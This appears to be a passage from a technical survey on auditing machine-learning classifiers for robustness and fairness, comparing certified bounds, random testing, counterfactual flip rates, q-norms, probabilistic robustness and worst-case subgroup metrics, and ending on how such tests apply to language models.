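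One model in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack, and its developers proved that the true value is at least 32.24%. Further attacks could therefore lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. The ranking gives no such lower limit for the 73.71% model.

The proof required a large loss of accuracy, as that model labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. An auditor who wanted the best performance under attack would still choose the 73.71% model, unless they expected someone to find a much stronger attack.

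A failed proof doesn't show that a flip exists. The calculated range is usually wider than the range of scores the model can produce, so it may cross the threshold when no actual score does. A successful proof covers only the stated neighbourhood. If the calculation allowed only small changes to each pixel, the proof doesn't rule out a flip when the photograph is rotated.

### What a clean run of random tests shows

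Random testing gives a different kind of assurance. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

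A rate below 0.1% can still matter if many people use the model. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The model has a 74% chance of getting through the 3,000 tests without a failure. Over the next 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

In a million uses, the classifier will fail about 100 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does, which is little if a film review is misfiled but can be serious if a patient is sent home by mistake.

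The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten loan applications are closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000. The bound also doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random and can reuse a single failing input. Nor can an auditor apply the formula to an attack that took 3,000 steps and found nothing, because those inputs aren't random either and each step depends on the one before.

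### No flips, unequal outcomes

Even a proof that no flip exists wouldn't show that a model treats groups equally on average. The earlier example of a lender that looks only at savings showed this for age, and the same can happen with race if a lender looks only at income. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants earn enough to be approved, the approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, even though changing only an applicant's race would never change the decision.

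Income here is a proxy, an input that carries information about group membership. Many people would defend its use, since income affects whether a borrower can repay. Now suppose a second lender approves everyone from the north of a city and refuses everyone from the south. If 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants live in the north, the approval rates are 90% and 10%, almost as if the lender had used race directly. The flip rate is still zero for both lenders, because changing only the stated race doesn't change either lender's decisions, so this test can't distinguish a relevant proxy from a pretext.

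The result depends on what the auditor changes. Some researchers define a counterfactual causally, so that changing a person's race also changes whatever race has caused, which might include income or address. Either lender could fail under that definition, but the auditor could no longer make a simple swap and would need a defensible account of how race affects income.

### Image classifiers with fewer flips and larger gaps

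The same problem occurs with photographs. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested whether reducing flips would also reduce the gap between the sexes. They used a generative image editor to change features such as facial hair and jawline in photographs from two standard collections, CelebA and LFW, to make women look like men and men look like women. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

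Many of the edits were poor. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least three marked as correct, which left 230 of 720 for CelebA and 144 of 632 for LFW. Five other people then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the apparent sex had changed correctly in over 96% of each set, and features such as hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in about 94% to 96%.

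Jung and colleagues measured the flip rate on these pairs and the group gap on the original test photographs. The group gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular label to photographs with the same true label. One training method, counterfactual pairing, penalised the network for representing a photograph and its edited version differently. The last row for each collection shows Jung and colleagues' own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation. All figures are percentages.

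| Collection | Training | Accuracy | Flip rate | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 |
| CelebA | Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 |
| CelebA | Knowledge distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 |
| LFW | Ordinary | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| LFW | Counterfactual pairing | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| LFW | Knowledge distillation | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

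On CelebA, pairing reduced the flip rate by three-quarters, from roughly 24 of the 230 pairs to 6, while the group gap rose by about 4 points. The rise could be partly due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap stayed near 50 points after pairing removed most of the flips.

The researchers attribute this to the classifier relying on another feature, such as hair length. Hair length is related to sex in these photographs, but a beard or jawline doesn't cause it, so the editor was supposed to leave it unchanged. A classifier can therefore ignore every feature the editor changes and still use hair length as a proxy for sex.

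A theorem limits how large the resulting gap can be if a classifier never flips when the apparent sex changes. For each possible appearance of the feature it is meant to recognise, such as hair colour, altering the proxy can change the classifier's output by at most some amount. The group gap can't exceed the average of these maximum changes. If altering hair length never changes the chance of the label "blond" by more than 10 percentage points, the gap is at most 10 points. Under the theorem's assumptions, a classifier that ignores the proxy completely has no gap.

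To test the explanation, they edited hair length in the CelebA photographs without changing the person's apparent sex. The ordinary classifier changed its answer for 15.27% of the photographs, and the one trained with counterfactual pairing did so for 20.37%. Training the network to ignore facial features seems to have made it rely more on hair.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation starts from an ordinary network, called the teacher, which depends less on hair length than the paired network does. For each photograph and its edited version, the program averages the teacher's two internal representations. It then trains a new network to produce that average for both versions. The new network changed its answer for only 10.85% of the hair edits, and its group gap on CelebA was 13.23 points. However, it changed its answer more often on CelebA than the paired network did, and it was 2.45 points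 less accurate than the ordinary network.

Earlier studies of tabular data had found that removing flips could also make outcomes fair between groups. Jung and colleagues point out that this holds only under certain causal conditions. In a table, a person's recorded sex can influence the other entries but can't be influenced by them. In a photograph, however, "sex" means a set of visible features that may share causes with hairstyle or accessories. Closing the group gap doesn't guarantee fewer flips either. On LFW, one method designed for group fairness reduced the gap from 7.66 to 2.15 points but the flip rate only from 18.06% to 16.07%.

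### A confidence interval for a search

A search can show more than whether a failing example exists. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) searches for a badly treated counterpart of each person in a test set, then summarises the results with ordinary statistics.

The auditor first chooses a distance *d* between people that ignores differences related to race or gender. Starting from a real person *x*<sub>0</sub> with correct label *y*<sub>0</sub>, the program changes the person's features step by step to increase

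*ℓ*(*x*, *y*<sub>0</sub>) − *λd*²(*x*, *x*<sub>0</sub>),

where *ℓ* is the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its score is, and *λ* sets the penalty for moving to a dissimilar person. After a fixed number of steps, it divides the new loss by the original one. A ratio of 1 means the search found no worse treatment.

The auditor averages the ratios over *n* people and calculates a confidence interval in the usual way. If *S* is the average ratio and *V* its standard deviation, the test declares the classifier unfair when

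*S* − 1.645 *V*/√*n* > 1.25.

This limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a classifier whose true average is within the tolerance to about 5% in large samples. Maity and colleagues took 1.25 from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that compares groups' selection rates in hiring. The analogy is loose, because a ratio of losses behaves differently from a ratio of hiring rates. With the common logarithmic loss, a drop from 90% to 87.5% in the probability of the correct label already increases the loss by 27%, even though the predicted label stays the same.

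The four classifiers tested predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. The group gaps are in percentage points and combine differences in true positive and false positive rates. The last two columns show the lower confidence limit for the loss ratio and how often the test found the classifier unfair.

| Classifier | Gender gap | Race gap | Lower limit for loss ratio | Declared unfair |
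|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −15.1 | −6.1 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Race and gender directions removed | −14.7 | −5.3 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 0.1 | −2.7 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained for individual fairness | −7.4 | −4.8 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

None of the classifiers' input features stated race or gender, so the ordinary network's group gaps must come from proxies. For the same reason, a test that changes only a race or gender field could not be run. Maity and colleagues could still search for unfair pairs because they trained models to predict race and gender from the input features, then treated two people as identical if they differed only in the directions those models used.

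The classifier trained for group fairness almost eliminated the gender gap but had the worst loss ratio. The one trained for individual fairness passed every time, but its training had used a distance and a search similar to the test's, so its success doesn't show that it would pass under another definition of similar people. It was also the least accurate, at 76.5% averaged over the two income classes, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary network.

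The confidence interval is for the average result of this particular search. It accounts for the uncertainty from testing a sample of people, but not for worse cases the search may have missed. An unfair classifier can pass if the search is short, so Maity and colleagues recommend running as many steps as is practical, and used 500 for the census data. The method also requires access to the model's gradients, which an outside auditor may not have. Because the method averages over people, a classifier may pass even if it treats a few of them very badly.

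### How many queries does an average need?

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the labels can still estimate average flip rates. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) calculates how many queries are needed to estimate robustness, individual fairness and group fairness. It defines the first two as the chance that a random change to a random input flips its label, and group fairness as the absolute difference in approval rates between groups. All three are expected-case metrics, so even an exact value wouldn't show whether a failing example exists.

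To estimate one of these quantities within a margin *ε*, their method needs on the order of 1/*ε* queries for robustness and individual fairness, and 1/*ε*² for group fairness. For a margin of 1 percentage point, that is roughly 100 and 10,000 queries. The actual numbers also depend on the confidence level and, for robustness and individual fairness, on the classifier. Plain random sampling needs on the order of 1/*ε*² queries for any of the three metrics.

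The saving comes from choosing queries that reveal the classifier's overall structure. With inputs and labels coded as +1 or −1, any classifier is a weighted sum of simple terms, each the product of some subset *S* of the inputs. The program repeatedly splits the collection of possible terms into groups, estimates the total squared weight of each group and discards those with little weight. Suppose the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each one flips with probability (1 − *ρ*)/2. Then

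flip rate = ½[ 1 − Σ<sub>*S*</sub> *ρ*<sup>∣*S*∣</sup> *w*<sub>*S*</sub>² ],

where *w*<sub>*S*</sub> is the weight of the term for subset *S*, and ∣*S*∣ is the number of inputs in it. If each input flips 10% of the time, *ρ* is 0.8. A classifier that copies one input has a flip rate of 10%, and one that multiplies two inputs has a flip rate of 18%.

Ajarra and colleagues equate the flip rate with the sum, which would give 80% for the classifier that copies one input. This mistake doesn't change the order of their query bounds, but it casts doubt on some of their experimental comparisons. In one test with 1,000 samples, they report an average error of 0.078 for their method and 0.333 for random sampling. The standard error of a flip rate from 1,000 independent random pairs is at most 0.016, so sampling error alone can't explain the 0.333.

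## What lies between the average case and the worst case?

The flip rate under random noise is an average, while the size of the smallest change that flips a label is a worst case. For a linear classifier, we can calculate one from the other, which explains why a model can look safe on the first measure and fragile on the second. The calculation also leads to a method that derives a guarantee from an average. Other metrics fall between the two extremes, giving bad cases extra weight without depending entirely on the single worst one.

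### Noise and distance for a linear classifier

Write a linear classifier's weighted total as *w*·*x* + *b*, with the label changing at zero. The shortest route from an input to the boundary runs along the direction of the weights, and its length is

*r* = ∣*w*·*x* + *b*∣ / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow. No perturbation shorter than *r* can flip the label.

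Now suppose we add noise instead. Each of the *d* inputs changes by an independent random amount from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. Only the part of the noise that points along the weights can affect the label, and that part has standard deviation *σ* however many inputs there are. It flips the label if it moves the input more than *r* towards the boundary, so

flip rate = Φ(−*r*/*σ*),

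where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

The total length of the noise does depend on the number of inputs. The squares of the *d* random amounts add up to about *dσ*², so the length is about *σ*√*d*. For example, a colour photograph with 32 × 32 pixels and three brightness values per pixel has 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. If the photograph is 0.5 from the boundary, the noise needed for a given flip rate is as follows.

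| Flip rate | *σ* | Typical length of the noise | Multiple of the worst-case distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.390 | 21.6 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.215 | 11.9 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.162 | 9.0 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.105 | 5.8 | 12 |

To reach a flip rate of 1%, the noise must be about 24 times as long as the worst perturbation. Noise of that length typically changes each value by around 55 of the 255 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. The worst perturbation would change each value by about 2 levels if it were spread evenly.

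*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the linear case, already known in 2015, to attackers who have only partial control and to curved boundaries. An attacker who can use only *m* randomly chosen directions, but picks the worst combination of them, needs a perturbation about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as *r*. With 31 of the 3,072 directions, or 1%, the factor is about 10 and the length is about 5. This attack succeeds almost every time, with a perturbation less than half as long as the noise that flips the label 1% of the time.

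For a curved boundary, Fawzi and colleagues proved that nearly the same formula holds if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For one random direction and the photograph above, their theorem requires a radius of at least 7,680, although the whole space of such photographs is only about 55 across. A network can fit the formula without meeting this strict condition, and in their experiments the leading image networks of the time closely matched the predicted values.

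Two inputs can both fail a worst-case test and still differ greatly in how often noise flips their labels. With *σ* = 0.215, a photograph 0.5 from the boundary has a flip rate of 1%, and one 0.1 from it has a rate of 32%. An attacker allowed perturbations of length 0.6 can flip both. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use this difference to find the most vulnerable inputs in a dataset. For neural networks, they treat the boundary near each input as flat and apply a version of the linear formula that also handles more than two labels. This takes much less computation than sampling, which needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image for a stable estimate. They also found that standard image models were considerably more sensitive to noise for some categories than for others, a difference that a single flip rate for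 the whole dataset would not show.

### Turning an average into a guarantee

The linear formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from how often noise changes the label. If noise with *σ* = 0.215 leaves the label unchanged 99% of the time, the distance is 0.215 × 2.326, or 0.5, because 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. This calculation isn't valid for a neural network, which may misclassify a small region close to the input that noise rarely hits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by changing the classifier.

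Their method, randomised smoothing, starts with any classifier *f* and builds a new one, *g*. To label an input, *g* adds noise to many copies of it, runs *f* on each copy and returns the most common label. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability of the second most common. Then *g* gives the same label to every input within a distance of

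*R* = (*σ*/2) [ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>) ],

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, and *f* labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the answer of *g*, whatever method the attacker uses.

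The proof relies on the worst case among all classifiers that would label 90% of the noisy copies "cat". When the attacker shifts the original photograph, the one that does worst is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length *t*, it still labels a share Φ(1.28 − *t*/*σ*) of the noisy copies "cat". This share stays above one half until *t* reaches 1.28*σ*, or 0.64. Any other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because *f* might be that linear classifier.

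The guarantee applies to *g*, not to *f*. If *f* mislabels a thin region of images very close to the photograph, a tiny perturbation can change its label, while *g* is unaffected because few noisy copies land in that region. An auditor who measures 90% agreement under noise therefore can't report a safe radius of 0.64 for the original model. To get that guarantee, the company would have to deploy the smoothed model, which needs many runs of *f* for every decision.

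Nobody can calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of 1.37 when *σ* is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 2.01. Large radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

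On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy fell as the guaranteed radius grew. At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier was both correct and provably stable on 49% of photographs, and it labelled 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. A perturbation of length 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each.

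### Ten losses and a dozen answers

Many auditors can't replace the classifier and want a metric that is stricter than an average but less severe than a maximum. Several metrics fit this description, and a short list of losses is enough to compare them. The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it is 0 when the model is fully confident in that label. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the model is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.693.

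Suppose an input has ten equally likely perturbations, with losses of

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.8.

The model gets the last two wrong. In the table, *ℓ* is the loss and P is the share of perturbations.

| Metric | Formula | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[*ℓ*] | – | 0.50 |
| *q*-norm | E[*ℓ*<sup>*q*</sup>]<sup>1/*q*</sup> | *q* = 2 | 0.94 |
| *q*-norm | As above | *q* = 10 | 2.22 |
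| *q*-norm | As above | *q* = 100 | 2.74 |
| Soft maximum | (1/*t*) ln E[e<sup>*tℓ*</sup>] | *t* = 1 | 1.04 |
| Quantile | Smallest *u* with P(*ℓ* > *u*) ≤ *ρ* | *ρ* = 10% | 0.80 |
| Quantile | As above | *ρ* = 20% | 0.40 |
| Tail average | Mean of the worst share *α* | *α* = 20% | 1.80 |
| Maximum | max *ℓ* | – | 2.80 |
| Share of errors | P(*ℓ* > 0.693) | – | 20% |
| Probabilistic robustness | Fail if the share of errors exceeds *ρ* | *ρ* = 10% | Fail |
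| Probabilistic robustness | As above | *ρ* = 20% | Pass |

Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.6 on all ten perturbations. Its mean, *q*-norms, soft maximum, tail average and maximum are all 0.6, and it makes no errors. The first model has a lower mean and 20% quantile, but the second is better on every other measure in the table that distinguishes them. An auditor who picks a metric after seeing the losses can therefore choose which model ranks higher.

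### The *q*-norm

*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the *q*-norm of the losses across perturbations. This is the same formula as the generalised mean used earlier for group gaps. It equals the mean at *q* = 1 and approaches the maximum as *q* grows, because raising losses to a high power makes the largest ones dominate.

Random sampling works badly when *q* is large, since most of the total comes from rare perturbations that the sample will probably miss. Rice and colleagues instead start from random perturbations and move gradually towards those with higher losses. At each stage, a perturbation's chance of selection is proportional to its original probability times *ℓ*<sup>*t*</sup>, with *t* rising from 0 to *q*. The geometric mean of the losses collected along the way estimates the *q*-norm. For an ordinary network at *q* =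 1,000, this method gave 4.99 and random sampling gave 1.22. The true value is probably higher, because both methods tend to miss the worst regions.

The experiment compared three networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and allowed each brightness value to change by up to 0.03. The first network had standard training, and the second trained on images with random noise. The third had adversarial training, which attacks each training image and trains the network on the altered version. The last column gives the average loss under an attack.

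| Training | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 | *q* = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Like the second model in the example above, the adversarially trained network has a fairly high loss that hardly varies. It is the worst of the three at *q* = 1 and the best at *q* = 100. At *q* = 10 it beats the standard network but not the one trained on noise. An audit that reported only the first and last columns would show that the ranking reverses, but not how much weight an auditor must put on rare perturbations before it does.

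Even at *q* = 1,000, the *q*-norm of the loss is far below the worst-case loss. For any loss *L*, the share of perturbations with a loss of at least *L* is at most (*q*-norm/*L*)<sup>*q*</sup>. For an image with the standard network's average values, the share with a loss as high as the attack's would be at most (4.991/18.142)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>560</sup>. The estimated norm could be too low, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it shows why nobody would find such a perturbation by chance.

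The main weakness of the *q*-norm is that *q* has no everyday meaning. An auditor could explain to a hospital why a model should make errors on at most 1% of perturbations, but would struggle to explain why *q* should be 50. The soft maximum's parameter *t* has the same problem.

### Allowing a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make this criticism and propose a setting that is easier to interpret. They count an input as a failure only if the model is wrong on more than a share *ρ* of its perturbations. The metric is the share of inputs that fail:

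E[ **1**{ P(*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*) > *ρ* } ],

where P is over random perturbations *x*′ of the input *x*, and *y* is the correct label. With *ρ* = 0, an input fails if there is any appreciable chance of an error. This is slightly weaker than an existence test, because a single failing perturbation can have zero probability under a continuous distribution.

For losses, the same idea gives the quantile in the table, which ignores the worst share *ρ* of perturbations. If the largest loss in the list were 28 instead of 2.8, the 20% quantile would still be 0.4, but the tail average would rise from 1.8 to 14.4. The tail average is never smaller than the quantile and is easier to reduce in training, so Robey and colleagues train on it. When they counted a CIFAR-10 image as robust if the model was right on 99% of the perturbations, their method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.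 It also took much less computing than adversarial training.

Other researchers use "probabilistic robustness" for the average, the probability that a randomly perturbed input gets the correct label. Models with the same average can differ on the measure that tolerates a fraction *ρ* of errors per image. Suppose one model is wrong on 1% of the perturbations of every image, and another is wrong on all perturbations of one image in 100 and right on everything else. Both average 99%. With *ρ* = 5%, the first model fails on no images and the second fails on 1% of them. With *ρ* = 0.5%, the first fails on every image and the second still fails on only 1%. The difference might not matter to a hospital that scans each patient once, but it should matter for a factory camera that photographs the same part thousands of times, since even a small chance of error adds up.

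### The worst group above a minimum size

The tail average has a direct counterpart in fairness. Kearns and colleagues weighted each subgroup's disparity by its size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, set a minimum size instead. They look for the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share *α* of the data and that the auditor can describe with chosen attributes *Z*, such as age and race:

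*W*<sub>*α*</sub> = max over subpopulations with share at least *α* of E[ *μ*(*Z*) ],

where *μ*(*Z*) is the average loss among people with attributes *Z*.

There may be infinitely many possible subpopulations, but the answer is the tail average of *μ*(*Z*). To find it, the auditor ranks people by the average loss for their attributes and averages those values over the worst share *α*.

The lender approved 50% of 1,000 men, 50% of 960 women under 70 and 10% of 40 older women. Suppose a refusal is a loss of 1 and *Z* is gender and age group. The overall refusal rate is 50.8%. With a minimum size of *α* = 2%, the worst subpopulation is the 40 older women, and its refusal rate is 90%. With *α* = 5%, it is the 40 older women and 60 other people, and the rate is 66%. With *α* = 20%, the rate is 54%, so close to the overall rate that an auditor could miss the problem.

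An auditor who can't choose a minimum subpopulation size can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest *α* that meets it. If this lender's limit is a refusal rate of 60%, the smallest *α* is 8%, so every subpopulation that makes up at least 8% of applicants is within the limit. Li and colleagues use this value as a certificate of robustness, with smaller values being better.

The choice of attributes matters as much as the size. If *Z* included everything about each application, the worst 5% would be any 100 people whom the lender refused, which would reveal nothing about a group. If *Z* included only age, older women would be grouped with older men, whose lower refusal rate would bring down the average.

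The tail average is also hard to estimate, because the auditor sees one loss for each person but not the average loss among people with the same attributes, and there may be only one 83-year-old Asian woman in the data. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, calculate the tail average on separate data, and correct for the second model's errors. Their example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The size of its errors varied far more by age and race together than by either alone, which illustrates the need to combine attributes. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, they would set *α* at 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

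### The largest disparity in a nearby population

An average disparity describes the population that supplied the data, but next year's applicants may differ slightly. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) calculate the largest disparity over all populations within a set distance of the data. They measure the distance between two populations by how far people's features would have to change to turn one into the other. These changes can't alter anyone's group or correct label, and the classifier doesn't use group membership.

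In the strictest version, each person's features can move by at most *δ*, which makes the largest disparity simple to calculate. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B. Another 4% of group A were refused but are within *δ* of approval, and 3% of group B were approved but are within *δ* of refusal. In the worst case, all of these people cross the boundary, and the disparity in favour of A grows from 5 percentage points to 12 (5 + 4 + 3). This metric takes the worst case over small changes to each person's features, then averages over the people in each group, so it combines the two criteria that Zhang and colleagues measured separately in 2021.

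People near the boundary matter more when one group is small. Ehyaei and colleagues show that the largest disparity can't exceed

∣current disparity∣ + (share of everyone within *δ* of the boundary) / (smaller group's share).

If 0.5% of applicants are near the boundary and the groups are equal in size, the second term is 1 point. If the smaller group makes up only 5% of applicants, the term is 10 points, because all the applicants near the boundary could belong to that group.

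A milder version limits the average movement rather than each person's, so a few people may move a long way while the rest stay put. The program calculates each person's distance from the boundary, then moves people across it, starting with those who add the most disparity per unit of distance, until the average movement reaches the limit.

Ehyaei and colleagues also tested how much an ordinary disparity varies between samples. For each of eight datasets, they trained one classifier and measured its disparity on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people. The results varied widely, especially for home equity loan applications. The researchers then trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of those applications, and the worst-case figure calculated from each sample was usually higher than the disparity in the full dataset. The worst-case figure therefore works as a cautious estimate, but an auditor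 must still choose *δ* and a way to measure distance between people. Dwork and colleagues also had difficulty choosing a distance measure for individual fairness.

### Who chooses the noise?

The biggest objection to the perturbation metrics is that all of them except the maximum depend on how likely each perturbation is. The ten losses in the earlier list were equally likely. If the worst perturbation occurred once in 1,000 times and the other nine remained equally likely, the mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the share of errors from 20% to 11%, while the maximum would stay at 2.8.

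Researchers usually choose uniform or Gaussian noise because it is convenient. Real noise can be quite different, since a camera may produce more of it in dark areas, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. Even the choice between simple distributions can matter. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network on photographs in 100 categories, with uniform and Laplace noise kept within the same limits. On photographs that it labelled correctly without noise, the network was right 83.5% of the time with uniform noise and 75.4% with Laplace noise.

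Their reply to the objection is to let the auditor choose a set of distributions, and report the lowest probability of a correct label under any of them:

min over distributions *ω* in the set of P<sub>*ω*</sub>(*f*(*x*′) = *y*).

If the set of distributions contains the true one, the result can't be too optimistic. But Wang and colleagues prove that if the set contains every distribution on the neighbourhood, the metric is the same as worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on a failing perturbation if there is one. The auditor therefore has to choose how wide the set is instead of choosing a single distribution.

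In the experiments, the set consisted of mixtures of bell curves, usually seven, which a small neural network adjusted to cause as many errors as possible. The program created the noise at low resolution and enlarged it smoothly to cover the image. When each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, one CIFAR-10 network was right on 97.2% of perturbations with uniform noise, 95.3% with Gaussian noise and 76.3% with the learned mixture. It was right on none of the images under the strongest attack.

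The 76.3% comes from the worst mixture that the program found, so it isn't a lower limit, though Wang and colleagues describe the metric as conservative. A better search could find a worse mixture, and their own results suggest that this is likely. They prove that noise that can adapt to each image should be at least as damaging as noise that can't, yet the model was right on 84.2% of perturbations when the mixture depended on the image and on only 73.3% when it didn't. When they used a different network to represent the images for the program, the estimate for the same classifier rose from 76.3% to 86.4%. An auditor should read such a figure like the result of a failed attack, as an upper limit on the quantity it is meant to measure.

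The method can still find weaknesses that uniform noise would miss. An auditor who knows which camera a company uses would do better to measure that camera's noise, and could then use the learned mixture as an extra stress test.

### Does training for one metric improve the others?

A model that labels every input in a neighbourhood correctly will also be correct under any random noise that stays within it, so worst-case training should help with noise. The reverse needn't hold. In the linear example, a classifier can withstand noise of length 11.9 on 99% of tries and still fail on a perturbation of length 0.5.

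The largest comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It compared 13 training methods using 229 image models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy both under attack and under random noise, and it usually beat methods designed specifically for noise, with little or no extra overhead. Training for random noise didn't generally give good accuracy under attack.

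Adversarial training made models less accurate on unaltered images and widened the gap between their performance on training data and on new data. The methods designed for noise did better on both measures. One hybrid method trains on an altered image surrounded by the largest possible region of errors, which removes more errors than training on an isolated error. It combined the advantages of both approaches, but training took longer.

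In the *q*-norm results, by contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had the highest average loss under random noise. This doesn't necessarily contradict *PRBench*, which counts correct labels, because a mean loss also rises when a model gives the correct label with less confidence. That lower confidence might matter to a hospital that uses a model's probabilities to rank patients, but not to one that uses only the labels.

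The newest method, from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), is meant to reduce the influence of extreme cases on adversarial training. It attacks each image several times and weights each altered version in proportion to e<sup>−*cℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is that version's loss and *c* is a positive constant. Ordinary adversarial training would count two altered versions with losses of 0.8 and 2.8 equally, but this method with *c* = 1 gives them weights of 88% and 12%. The researchers report that this consistently improved accuracy under random noise, and that adding the weights to a standard form of adversarial training could improve it too.

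They justify the method with a lower limit on the probability of a correct label under noise, which they write in terms of the difference between two distributions. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

P(correct) ≥ 1 − E[*ℓ*] / (smallest loss that an error can have).

This is Markov's inequality. The ten losses above have a mean of 0.5, and an error has a loss of at least 0.693, so the lower bound on accuracy is 28%, well below the model's actual 80%. Ordinary training on random noise also raises this bound by lowering the mean loss. With unlimited samples, the weights would cancel the effect of choosing the images by attack, and the two methods would have the same goal. Any advantage must come from how training works with a small number of samples, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

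Zhao and Khastgir co-wrote all three of the recent studies of random noise described here (the comparison of training methods, the learned mixture and the weighted attacks). All three studies tested image classifiers, for which small random changes are easy to define. Text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise, so anyone applying these metrics to it must first decide how likely each rewording is.

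## How do the tests change when the classifier is a language model?

To test a language model that shortlists job applicants or flags comments, auditors often send it both versions of a counterfactual pair, a method called counterfactual prompting. But most language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. A harmless rewording can also change the answer, so a single flip may have nothing to do with the group.

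### Two runs of the same model

Suppose a model approves an applicant with probability 0.9, whatever the group. Two runs disagree if one approves and the other refuses, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

If an auditor submits many such applications once under each group label, the decision will flip for about 18% of them, even though the model ignores the label. With ten applications, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.82<sup>10</sup>, or 86%, so the model would usually fail an existence test based on single runs. Random flips affect the average disparity less because they go equally often in each direction. With 1,000 applications, the average disparity would usually be within 2.6 percentage points of zero.

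Both tests make more sense when applied to the model's probabilities. Write *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) for the chance that the model approves application *x* under label A, and *p*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) for the chance under label B. The model fails the existence test if

there is some *x* with ∣*p*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) − *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)∣ > *ε*,

where *ε* is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The average disparity is

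E[ *p*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) − *p*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ].

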